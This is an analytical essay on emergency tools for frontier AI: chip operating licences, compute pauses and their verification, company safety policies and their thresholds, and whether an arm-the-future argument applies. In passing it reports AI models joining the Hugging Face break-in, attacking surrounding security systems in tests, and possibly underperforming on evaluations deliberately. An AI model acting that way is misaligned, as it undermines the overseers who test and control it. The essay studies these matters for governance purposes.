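The grades measure difficulty rather than time, so any timetable is a rough estimate. Manufacturers already know who bought their chips, and a government could demand those records within months. Tracing chips that buyers have resold or smuggled would take longer. Chips that report their own location would take much longer still, because a new design typically needs two or three years to reach the market and then has to displace the old ones. Barnett and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold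 in two years. At that rate, if every new chip had the feature, nine-tenths of all computing power would have it two years after its introduction, or four to five years from now. The other tenth would equal all the computing power in use when the feature was introduced, which would be enough to train the frontier models of that time.

Monitoring large sites could begin sooner. A data centre with tens of thousands of AI chips uses so much electricity and cooling that it is hard to hide from satellites. Governments could probably place inspectors and cameras in the largest sites within a year of agreeing on access, though reaching that agreement might take much longer.

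Limits on training compute are easy to specify but become less effective as methods improve. If researchers halve the compute needed for a given model every year, after two years a run of 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations produces what used to take 10²⁶. The agreement would have to lower its limit repeatedly or restrict research into better methods. Tracking where leading researchers work gets the top grade for technical readiness, but that grade is little guide to whether the tracking is acceptable. Defining which research to ban needs more work, and any definition would probably include some harmless computer science.

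Controlling the production of AI chips may be the quickest way to slow the growth of computing power. A few dozen advanced factories make these chips, and rival countries could confirm from satellite images and electricity use that a factory had closed. Barnett and colleagues think a moratorium on new AI chips could delay dangerous AI by decades, perhaps even without controls on existing chips. They wrote this in 2025 and assumed that the hardware for dangerous AI might not exist yet. That assumption is harder to rely on after the Hugging Face intrusion.

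### How a chip operating licence would work

A chip operating licence is a short digital message that permits one chip to do a limited amount of work. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that stop without a fresh licence. The scheme relies on public-key cryptography, which web browsers use to check that a site is genuine. A licensing authority signs each licence with a secret key. Every chip carries the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one.

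Suppose the authority licenses a month's work at a time. A circuit in the chip generates a random number, which the data centre sends to the authority with the chip's serial number. The authority checks that the chip is at a declared site where inspectors have found no violations. It then signs a message containing the random number and the amount of work allowed. The chip verifies the message and resets an internal counter, which runs down as the chip works. The chip stops when the counter reaches zero. Each request uses a new random number, so the operator cannot reuse an old licence.

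To impose a pause, the licensing authority would stop issuing licences, and heavily used chips would use up their existing ones within about a month. Shorter licences would make a pause faster, but they would also make an accidental failure at the authority more dangerous for everyone who depends on the chips.

The licence limits how much work a chip does, but not what kind. A chip that runs a hospital's scheduling agent needs the same permission as one that trains a new model. Governments could partly solve this by limiting how fast chips communicate with each other. Pretraining a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, while answering a customer's request usually takes far fewer. The limit is less effective against post-training, because much of that work is running a model many times and scoring its answers.

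An owner could also open the chip and try to disable the circuit that checks licences, so the 2025 proposal would scatter thousands of independent checking circuits across each chip. Control of the secret key is a political problem as well as a technical one. If Washington and Beijing each held a key and chips required both signatures, neither government could secretly license its own chips. But either could stop the other's chips by refusing to sign, and a major power seems unlikely to accept that for chips its economy relies on.

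### The July 2026 letter

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development means AI systems doing the research that produces their successors. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines pacing as controlling when AI above a specified level of capability is developed. The letter therefore asked for the ability to pause rather than an immediate pause, though some signatories wanted more. According to Axios, Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and said that survival required a coordinated slowdown.

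The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, examined the letter's three main claims, which are that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that an option to pace it is a good response. IFP found some empirical support for the first claim. The length of the software tasks AI can complete was doubling about every seven months, and leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expected full automation of AI research by 2028. But Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration in overall capabilities as of August. IFP judged that the other two claims rest more on qualitative argument, but that the danger is serious enough to justify preparing.

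If company leaders are right about 2028, chip features that take four or five years to spread will arrive too late. Governments would have to rely on inspections and intelligence in the meantime. IFP accepts this and recommends that US intelligence agencies learn to find and monitor foreign data centres without the other country's cooperation.

IFP's version of pacing is much milder than MIRI's halt. Once automated research crossed a specified danger threshold, companies would have incentives to move chips and staff from the riskiest work to safety research or serving customers. AI could still improve much faster than it does today. IFP argues that even this version depends on better verification, because without it governments could enforce an international agreement only through large-scale inspections or by closing data centres, and "pacing" might become a euphemism for pausing.

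### Verifying what a data centre is doing

IFP describes several ways for one country to check how another uses its chips without seeing its secrets. Power readings from meters on existing equipment could indicate what type of work the chips are running. Secure circuits inside the chips could certify how the owner uses the chips. A trusted AI inspector could examine confidential records, report only whether the owner broke the agreement, and then have its memory wiped.

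The fourth way is to re-run a random sample of a data centre's declared work and compare the results. Suppose inspectors re-run one job in a hundred, and any falsely described job in the sample fails the comparison. A developer that splits a forbidden project into 100 falsely described jobs escapes detection with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. With 300 jobs the probability falls to about 5 per cent. Inspectors can therefore catch large projects by re-running a small share of the jobs, but only if they know the data centre exists and it declares all its work.

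None of these methods is mature. Even by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification, and most of the promising ideas have no working prototype. IFP wants the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, to lead a consortium with industry. The consortium would provide test hardware, which is a bottleneck because a single rack of AI servers can cost more than $3 million. It would also build a pilot data centre to test whether the methods work together at a reasonable cost. Two government research funders, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the National Science Foundation, would run their own programmes alongside the consortium.

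The most useful recommendation is probably a competition in which teams try to cheat on mock agreements about how they use their chips. Each team would receive a small cluster and could win prizes by breaking the agreements undetected or by proving that another team had broken them. Countries would have strong reasons to cheat on a real agreement, so a system that has only worked among cooperative engineers offers little reassurance.

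### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had voluntarily postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces the relevant passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei said Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment (making models behave as intended) and better protection against theft of the model's weights. No incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

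EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) notes that the delay applies to pretraining and not to all the company's research. Amodei does not present the delay as the start of a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

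The AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks the modelling slightly understates the effect, but three days is only about 7 per cent of six weeks.

Six weeks is how late one training run starts, while the estimate concerns when AI reaches a dangerous level, which depends on all the research leading up to it. During the delay, Anthropic's researchers can still test methods on smaller models, with help from existing models. The run can then use what they learned, so the resulting model may be better than one started in November. The company mainly loses six weeks of the new model's help with research. The delay may still be worthwhile, since its stated purpose was to have better security in place before the model existed.

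In modelling, measures that slow research itself have larger effects. One is a waiting period, during which a company may not use a newly trained model for AI research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for the industry. Another is a cap on the share of computing power that goes to making models more capable.

| Measure | Modelled delay | Source |
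|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months to the same two points | Lifland |
| 15 per cent cap on computing for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year to an "intelligence explosion" | Larsen and Dean |

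In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) obtain similar results for waiting periods, estimating that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They use the AI Futures Project's own model, so this is not independent confirmation. They explain that the delays are short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. A waiting period still achieves more than a single late run because it applies to every new model. Larsen and Dean (2026), who propose the cap in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, think even a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to set up a more durable agreement.

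Anthropic's delay also shows how hard it is to verify a pause. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked how outsiders could tell a real pause from a normal cycle, in which the company had finished one group of models and would have spent the time on post-training anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose a sham. That may be true, but a competitor deciding whether to slow down too would want better evidence. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made a similar criticism of earlier temporary slowdowns and called for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Anthropic has said that a wider pause would need both participation from the leading companies and a credible way to show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

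### What happens when a pause ends?

Some of the progress that a pause prevents may happen quickly once the pause ends. Researchers call this built-up potential an overhang. If factories keep making chips during a pause, developers will have far more computing power when they restart than when they stopped. If research continues while training stops, better methods will accumulate too. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, gives this "algorithmic overhang" as a reason to delay the use of new models rather than their training. The worry resembles termination shock in solar geoengineering, the rapid warming that would follow if the cooling stopped suddenly.

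The model in Gan (2026), *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, can be used to test the part of this worry that concerns chips. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control. Both numbers are the AI Futures Project's judgements. Gan notes that other estimates are much lower, and that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 per cent.

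In the model, computing power doubles every six months, whether or not developers pause. Research speed rises with the square root of the computing power used for it, so four times as much makes research twice as fast. More capable AI systems also speed up research. Danger comes from both "state hazard", which builds up every month that an AI system of a given capability exists, and "step hazard", which comes from each advance to a more capable system and is the same however quickly developers make that advance.

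Suppose developers stop for the first 12 months and learn nothing about safety. Their computing power quadruples in the meantime, so they resume at twice the speed they would otherwise have had at that stage. By Gan's equations, they finish in about month 23. The year's pause delays the final result by only about five months, which supports the belief that progress catches up.

Faster progress after a pause nevertheless makes catastrophe less likely in Gan's model. Gan measures the total danger as a cumulative hazard, H, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e⁻ᴴ. At full speed, H is 1.386 and the probability is 75 per cent. Waiting adds 0.028 to H, a small amount because the early AI model is not very dangerous. The faster progress afterwards subtracts 0.201, because the world spends less of the period with the more dangerous AI models that follow. H therefore falls to 1.213, and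 the probability to about 70.3 per cent.

This result depends heavily on the assumption about step hazard. Developers who advance twice as fast may have less chance to notice problems, which could make each advance more dangerous. If step hazard rose in proportion to speed, Gan's equations would give a probability of about 78 per cent after the same pause, so the overhang would make matters worse. Nobody has measured how step hazard varies with speed, and the relationship can't be determined from the model.

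Under Gan's original assumptions, a 12-month pause in which nobody learns anything raises the risk if it begins after month 12.8, because the world spends the year with a model that is already dangerous. This is a problem for an emergency tool, because governments are most likely to order a pause after something alarming has happened.

What developers do during the pause has a much larger effect. If they move their research computing to safety work for the first 12 months and then resume development at its original pace, the risk in Gan's scenario falls from 75 to 15 per cent. The size of this reduction depends on the assumed productivity of safety research, which Gan fitted to another AI Futures Project judgement.

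That scenario also avoids a sudden rush by limiting how fast developers restart. After a year's growth in computing power, they need only one-eighth of their chips, instead of half, to follow the original schedule. An agreement could therefore release chips for research gradually, though inspectors would have to stay after the pause to check that developers kept to the limit. A moratorium on chip production would prevent the computing overhang. In Gan's model, however, a pause without growth in computing power does not lead to a faster finish, so if researchers also learn nothing about safety, the pause slightly raises the risk.

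In Gan's model, a pause stops all research on more capable AI, so the model does not test what happens if better methods build up during the pause. Anthropic's delay is closer to that case because its research continues. Gan also leaves out rivals, except through a 12-month limit on how far a developer may fall behind schedule. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China. On that view, the United States would need a verifiable agreement with China before its lead ran out.

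## Do promises to stop at a set danger level work as emergency tools?

Shutdown infrastructure and pause capacity make it possible to stop, but somebody still has to decide when. Conditional commitments, the third kind of emergency tool, settle part of that decision in advance. By December 2025, twelve companies had published sets of these commitments, usually called frontier safety policies, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026).

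A complete promise has five parts: a capability to test for, a threshold, a measure that takes effect when a model crosses the threshold, someone who judges whether it has, and a consequence for breaking the promise.

### One promise, part by part

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a useful example because the company has had to apply the framework's strictest provision. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. For cyberattacks, OpenAI uses automated tests to measure how well a model can find flaws in software and write programs that exploit them. It can add trials by human experts when its reviewers want more evidence.

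A model reaches the first of two thresholds, "High," if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the second, "Critical," if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a broad goal.

At the High level, OpenAI calls for safeguards before release and tighter security during development. At the Critical level, it promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard, so it controls what would end the halt.

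The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from several departments, judges the test results along with any other evidence, and no score automatically determines the outcome. The group makes a recommendation, which the company's top leadership can reject, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

The framework is weakest on the consequences of a violation. Employees can report a suspected violation, and OpenAI promises to investigate and take corrective action it considers proportionate. The framework sets no penalty and gives nobody outside the company the power to enforce it.

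### Agreeing before anyone knows when, or who pays

Governments usually prepare for emergencies by ranking them on likelihood and harm. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that this works badly for AI because expert forecasts of its progress differ by orders of magnitude. Even a correct ranking can lead to poor preparation. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's list of national risks from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for the symptomless spread that characterized COVID-19.

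A conditional commitment specifies who will act and how, without requiring a forecast of when. A company that expects dangerous hacking ability next year and one that expects it in 2040 can sign the same promise, since the second thinks it won't have to act on it for a long time. Both still have to foresee the kind of danger, because they can't set a threshold for an ability that nobody has thought to test.

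Companies also make these promises before anyone knows whom they will hold back. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. No one could be sure which company would reach a threshold first, and a company may accept a rule that could hold it back if the rule is as likely to hold back a rival. This works less well once there are clear leaders, because they can guess that the rule will apply to them first. Agreeing early also does nothing to keep a company to the rule once the uncertainty is gone. Zhang and colleagues report that eight of the twenty had not even published the safety policy they promised.

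### Astra reaches the threshold

OpenAI had to act on its promise in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, an unreleased model. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and extended its monitoring to everything Astra did as an agent.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (post-training based on rewards) on the latest models intended for release. The largest planned run was still on hold at that point and restarted on 28 August.

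By 1 September OpenAI was sure about Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model had a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in software that browsers use to run web pages. Astra also did well on that test, during which it found and used two unreported flaws. Experts then had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it produced working attacks on both.

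According to the same announcement, Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI published its *Safety overview* (2026) with the launch two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

There is some evidence that OpenAI kept its promise. It held back an expensive training run, restricted access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, and reported real improvements. In tests designed to tempt a model into attacking the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56 per cent of cases and Astra never did. In tests designed to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, up from 59 per cent for Sol. Other safeguards would still have to catch the remaining one in twelve or so.

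But the framework calls for a halt to development, and OpenAI continued smaller-scale training throughout. The company could reply that the halt applies only once it has formally judged a model Critical. By then it had also judged the safeguards sufficient, so on that reading it never had to halt. OpenAI was sensible to start work on safeguards before the formal judgement, but an outsider who relied on the word "halt" would have expected development to stop.

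The threshold doesn't explain the whole slowdown either, because the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face break-in, the incident that did most to slow OpenAI down. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the break-in, had been rated only High, which is below the level at which the company had promised to stop.

OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company was still rewriting it on 18 August. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI denies. Even if the team is intact, its members work for the company whose product they assess.

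### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy in September 2023. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without such safeguards.

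Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone. It argues that total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. This is a serious argument, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen, so Anthropic gave up the promise in anticipation of a time when it would be hard to keep.

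Two promises to delay remain, both for models that could transform AI research. Anthropic defines these as models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that help to double the pace of AI progress, so that two years' progress happens in one. If more computing power and better methods together normally produce a ninefold gain each year, the threshold is an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year.

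If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it promises to delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its lead. It also promises that, if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when the temptation to hurry is greatest. Anthropic could still pause then, and says it would strongly consider doing so. It did postpone a training run in November without being obliged to. But because Anthropic hasn't promised to pause in that situation, other companies can't plan on it.

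METR's policy director warned that without clear thresholds, danger could build up gradually without ever setting off an alarm. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post defending the change, notes that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions specifically mentioned dropping key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The post concedes that it was easy to get the impression of a company "binding ourselves to the mast". If the defence is right, the old promise was weaker than many people believed.

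OpenAI had made its own exception ten months earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a Critical model if a rival had already released a similar one. In that case, the framework requires OpenAI to confirm that the rival lacks comparable safeguards, announce the change, remain more protective than the rival, and judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise.

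### Different thresholds for the same model

The three leading developers measure different things and make different promises in their policies. The table compares Anthropic's July 2026 version, OpenAI's from April 2025 and Google DeepMind's from September 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | Two levels, defined by what the model can do | One level, defined by how much extra harm is likely |
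| Known biological weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Meaningful help to novices | Help to groups with low to medium resources that makes severe harm more likely |
| Role of competitors | Promises to delay only if well ahead, or if all rivals are careful | May relax safeguards if a rival releases a similar model without them | Warns that its framework protects society only if others do as much |

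*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., July 2026) shows the practical effect with two models from April. Evaluators had tested both on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two of ten. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards and limited access to some abilities. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so nothing in it applied to Mythos Preview's greater hacking ability. Anthropic may still have taken precautions, but it had not promised any.

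Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum, in which any model that completes the network attack even once, within a set computing budget, triggers stronger safeguards at every company. They justify such minimums by estimating expected harm, which is the number of attempted attacks times the chance that each succeeds times the damage per success. If criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2 per cent succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage, the expected harm is $20 million a year. If AI doubles the attempts and raises the success rate to 3 per cent, it adds $40 million, for a total of $60 million. The estimate then rises or falls with how freely the company releases the model.

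Their central estimate is that the most advanced models would cause about $68 billion of added harm a year if anyone could buy access. Most of the inputs are their own guesses, and the calculation leaves out the benefits of AI that helps defenders, so the number means little. They say they are confident only that the harm exceeds $1 billion. They found too little evidence to propose a number for biological weapons, but they think a shared threshold for automated AI research, based on the rate of progress, is already workable.

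### When the author moves the line

Shared definitions would also make it harder for a company to change a threshold just as its models approach it. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times in under three years, five of them in 2026. Some revisions tightened the policy. One in April gave the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, the power to request outside reviews.

Other changes are harder to judge. One threshold covered models that significantly help expert teams create new biological or chemical weapons. In April 2026, Anthropic conceded that, read literally, this described many existing models, but argued that the literal reading did not match the risk it had in mind. In May it reworded the threshold to cover models that can stand in for one of the few world-leading specialists such a project would otherwise need.

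The new wording may well be better. People who write a definition years before the technology exists will often get it wrong, and a policy that nobody could correct would be dangerous too. But a company that wanted to avoid its obligations would also say it was correcting a mistake, and outsiders have little way to tell whether that is true. The company could remove some of the suspicion by applying the old threshold to models already in training and the new one only to later models.

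### Putting the promises into law

A law could supply the missing penalty. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act will do much the same from January 2027, with fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. These sums are small for a company with revenue of $10 billion a year, which takes in $1 million in less than an hour.

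Both laws leave the content of the promise largely to the developer, which is a bigger problem than the size of the fine. A duty to follow its own policy does little to constrain a developer that can replace the policy first. Anthropic, for example, dropped its commitment to pause eight weeks after SB 53 took effect.

European rules are more specific about content. Developers that follow the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI define levels of risk, including at least one that no current model has reached, and estimate when they will reach it. Companies can use the code to show that they comply with binding law. It seems to have had some effect. The code covers four dangers, including loss of control and harmful manipulation, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from the document applied to Astra, has risk levels for the same four. The Preparedness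 Framework has no thresholds for manipulation, which OpenAI chose in 2025 to handle elsewhere.

China could build such promises into its existing emergency planning. In February 2025, its National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Chinese emergency planning has four phases: prevention, early warning, response and recovery. Zhang and colleagues suggest that frontier safety policies could serve the first two. A developer would choose danger levels and safeguards in the prevention phase, and regular tests would provide early warning. Response and recovery would need separate measures, such as powers to suspend a dangerous model and exercises based on past incidents.

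Companies in China must already register a generative AI service and pass a security assessment before offering it to the public. Under the proposal, they would also have to test the model for catastrophic risks and submit a safety policy with several thresholds beyond the current model's abilities. Regulators could refuse to register a model whose developer had not done so. A refusal would hurt a company far more than California's fine, and the company could not avoid it by rewriting its policy.

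This is still only a proposal, and China's current rules mostly cover content and ordinary security. Three of the 13 Chinese developers in one survey had published risk test results. Registration also happens just before public release, so it would come too late for a model that escaped during internal testing.

### Checking from outside

Independent testers can establish whether a model has crossed a threshold, at least for some abilities. Britain's AI Security Institute measured Mythos Preview's hacking skill without relying on Anthropic's own tests. Its results triggered no action under Anthropic's policy, because nobody has to act on a test result unless somebody has promised to. Tests can also understate an ability if a model deliberately performs badly, a possibility OpenAI's framework lists as a research subject.

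It is harder to check whether the safeguards are good enough. Roughly once a year, Anthropic commissions a review of whether it followed its main procedures, but the review does not cover whether its decisions were sound. Outside experts must assess its risk reports when a model crosses the threshold for automating AI research and the published report leaves out important information, and they may publish their disagreements. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy still make the final decision, but the board and the trust must also approve it if the case for continuing relies heavily on risks that other companies are creating anyway. These arrangements make a bad decision more embarrassing, which has some value, but they don't let an outsider stop it.

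### Promises that depend on other companies

Anthropic's objection to pausing alone would be much weaker if its competitors had to pause too. Mutual promises are meant to achieve this, but if two companies each promise to be careful provided the other is, both can carry on as before without breaking their word. Such promises have no effect until each company has good evidence of what the other is doing. The Seoul commitments gave companies no way to get that evidence, and many signatories did not even complete the paperwork.

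On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a new agreement to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future*. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, developers would agree on a limit and raise it in steps, and they would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before each step. The proposal resembles the existing company policies, except that the whole industry would share one threshold and no company could move it alone.

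The agreement needs a measure of ability that rivals can compare. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. A better model that typically gives it a probability of one in five has a perplexity of 5. Perplexity is useful in an agreement between competitors because it takes little compute to calculate and is a single number.

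Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that using it as the measure would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

These objections are connected. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, so it can make the model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. A developer that had reached the agreed limit could therefore keep building more dangerous models without breaking the rules. It would also rely more on the kind of training that OpenAI suspended after the Hugging Face break-in.

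Kaplan's criticism is a reason to reject perplexity as the measure, not to reject agreed limits. A threshold based on dangerous tasks, like the simulated network attack, would be harder to evade through reinforcement learning because it measures the ability directly. But such tests soon become too easy. Once a model scores 100 per cent, as Astra did on the public hacking test, the test can no longer measure how much more dangerous the next model is.

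## Does the arm-the-future argument hold for AI?

Gardiner's nine steps apply to AI if we replace mitigation with prevention, a climate catastrophe with an AI catastrophe, and sulphate injection with a drastic stop. A drastic stop means a broad shutdown, a long pause, or keeping a promise to do either. The table shows how well each step holds for the three kinds of emergency tool.

| Step | Shutdown infrastructure | Pause capacity | Conditional commitments |
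|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prevention is by far the best way to deal with dangerous AI. | Holds | Changes: a pause is late prevention | Changes: keeping the promise is prevention |
| 2. The world has made little progress on it. | Partly true, but not needed | Partly true | Partly true |
| 3. There is little reason to expect better soon. | Uncertain, but not needed | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| 4. Without much more progress, people may have to choose between an AI catastrophe and a drastic stop. | Changes: small cases have already occurred | Changes: years away, not decades | Changes: years away, not decades |
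| 5. Both are bad. | Holds only for broad shutdowns | Holds | Fails for the promise itself |
| 6. The drastic stop is less bad. | Usually holds | Depends on timing and rivals | Depends on the measure promised |
| 7. So people who have to choose should stop. | Follows where step 6 holds | Follows where step 6 holds | Follows where step 6 holds |
| 8. Unless preparation begins soon, they will not have that choice. | Partly fails: local switches exist | Holds | Mostly fails: companies can stop without a promise |
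| 9. So serious preparation should begin now. | Holds | Holds if preparing does little harm | Holds only if somebody can enforce the promise |

Steps 2 and 3 are harder to check for AI than for climate change. Gardiner could cite a rise of almost thirty per cent in carbon emissions, but no single figure measures progress on preventing AI crises. California, New York and the EU have passed AI laws, and OpenAI has improved its monitoring. But Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause, and an Associated Press report in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), found in September that Congress had done little to restrain the industry. The forecast in step 3 has become less certain since Democrats won control of the next Congress in November, because many of them want stricter rules.

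The case for shutdown infrastructure doesn't need either step, because even a careful developer in a well-regulated country can make a mistake. Someone who is optimistic about AI regulation can therefore support an off switch without contradiction. The arm-the-future argument for sulphate research, by contrast, depends on the assumption that mitigation is failing.

### How stopping AI differs from cooling the Earth

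Sulphate injection cools the planet while the carbon dioxide that warms it keeps building up. Gardiner describes the proposal as a volcanic eruption lasting decades and possibly centuries. An AI shutdown, by contrast, acts on the source of the harm. Once every copy of a dangerous agent has stopped, nobody has to keep acting to contain the danger. Much of what makes sulphate injection so unattractive in step 5 therefore does not apply to a shutdown.

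A pause also addresses the cause of the danger, because it stops developers from creating more dangerous models. It may leave an overhang, but the resulting danger is less automatic than termination shock. Developers still have to train the new models when the pause ends, and governments can make them do it slowly.

A pause has more in common with late mitigation than with geoengineering, as an older version of the climate argument shows. According to the climate scientist Stephen Schneider, whom Gardiner cites, a US National Academy of Sciences panel had doubts about geoengineering in 1992 until somebody described a future with three options: drastically cutting back the fossil-fuel economy, enduring a climate catastrophe, or using geoengineering as the least evil. A pause resembles the drastic cutback, which Gardiner's nine steps leave out and which geoengineering was supposed to make unnecessary.

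The resemblance creates a political problem for advocates of pause capacity. Sulphate appeals to governments partly because nobody has to give up coal to use it. A pause would require companies to give up faster development, which they refused to do for the sake of prevention. Whatever blocked slower development will also block the pause, unless an emergency changes the companies' minds or incentives.

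On the other hand, preparing for an AI pause also helps with prevention. A register of AI chips, for example, would help a regulator enforce ordinary limits on training even if nobody ever ordered a pause. Preparing to spray sulphate, such as by building aircraft for it, does nothing to cut emissions.

Pausing AI development has the same weakness as late climate mitigation. It would leave the models that already exist, including any that people have downloaded, just as closing every coal plant in 2070 would leave the carbon dioxide already in the air.

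The timing is different too. In Gardiner's argument, the choice is fifty years or more away, so one generation prepares a tool for another. If company leaders are even roughly right that AI will automate its own research by 2028, the people preparing AI emergency tools will be among those who need them. Gardiner accepts that this matters morally, noting that geoengineering to buy time may endanger people now alive more than their descendants, in which case it hardly counts as passing the burden on. A government that may have to shut down systems in its own hospitals next year is in a similar position. Some people would still create a danger that others suffer, but the divide is mainly between a few companies and everybody else rather than between generations.

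Schelling's objection that new technology might make early preparation worthless could still apply to AI, even though a shorter wait leaves less time for change. AI moves so quickly that a switch designed for today's data centres could be obsolete in three years. A decision about which official may order a shutdown will probably last longer than the technical design.

The last difference is in the harm the tools do. Sulphate does harm by altering the climate, while an AI shutdown does harm by disrupting the people who depend on the system and by giving power to whoever controls the switch. Disruption is fairly easy to study in advance. For example, a hospital can spend a day without its scheduling agent and see what goes wrong. Step 6 is therefore easier to check for AI than for sulphate.

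A drill can show that a switch works, but it can't show whether a government would abuse it, for example by using it against a company that had angered the president. Control over the world's AI chips could also do harm before any emergency, because whoever had it could threaten every business that needs them. This makes pause capacity closer than a narrow shutdown system to Gardiner's example of training torturers, where the preparation is itself harmful.

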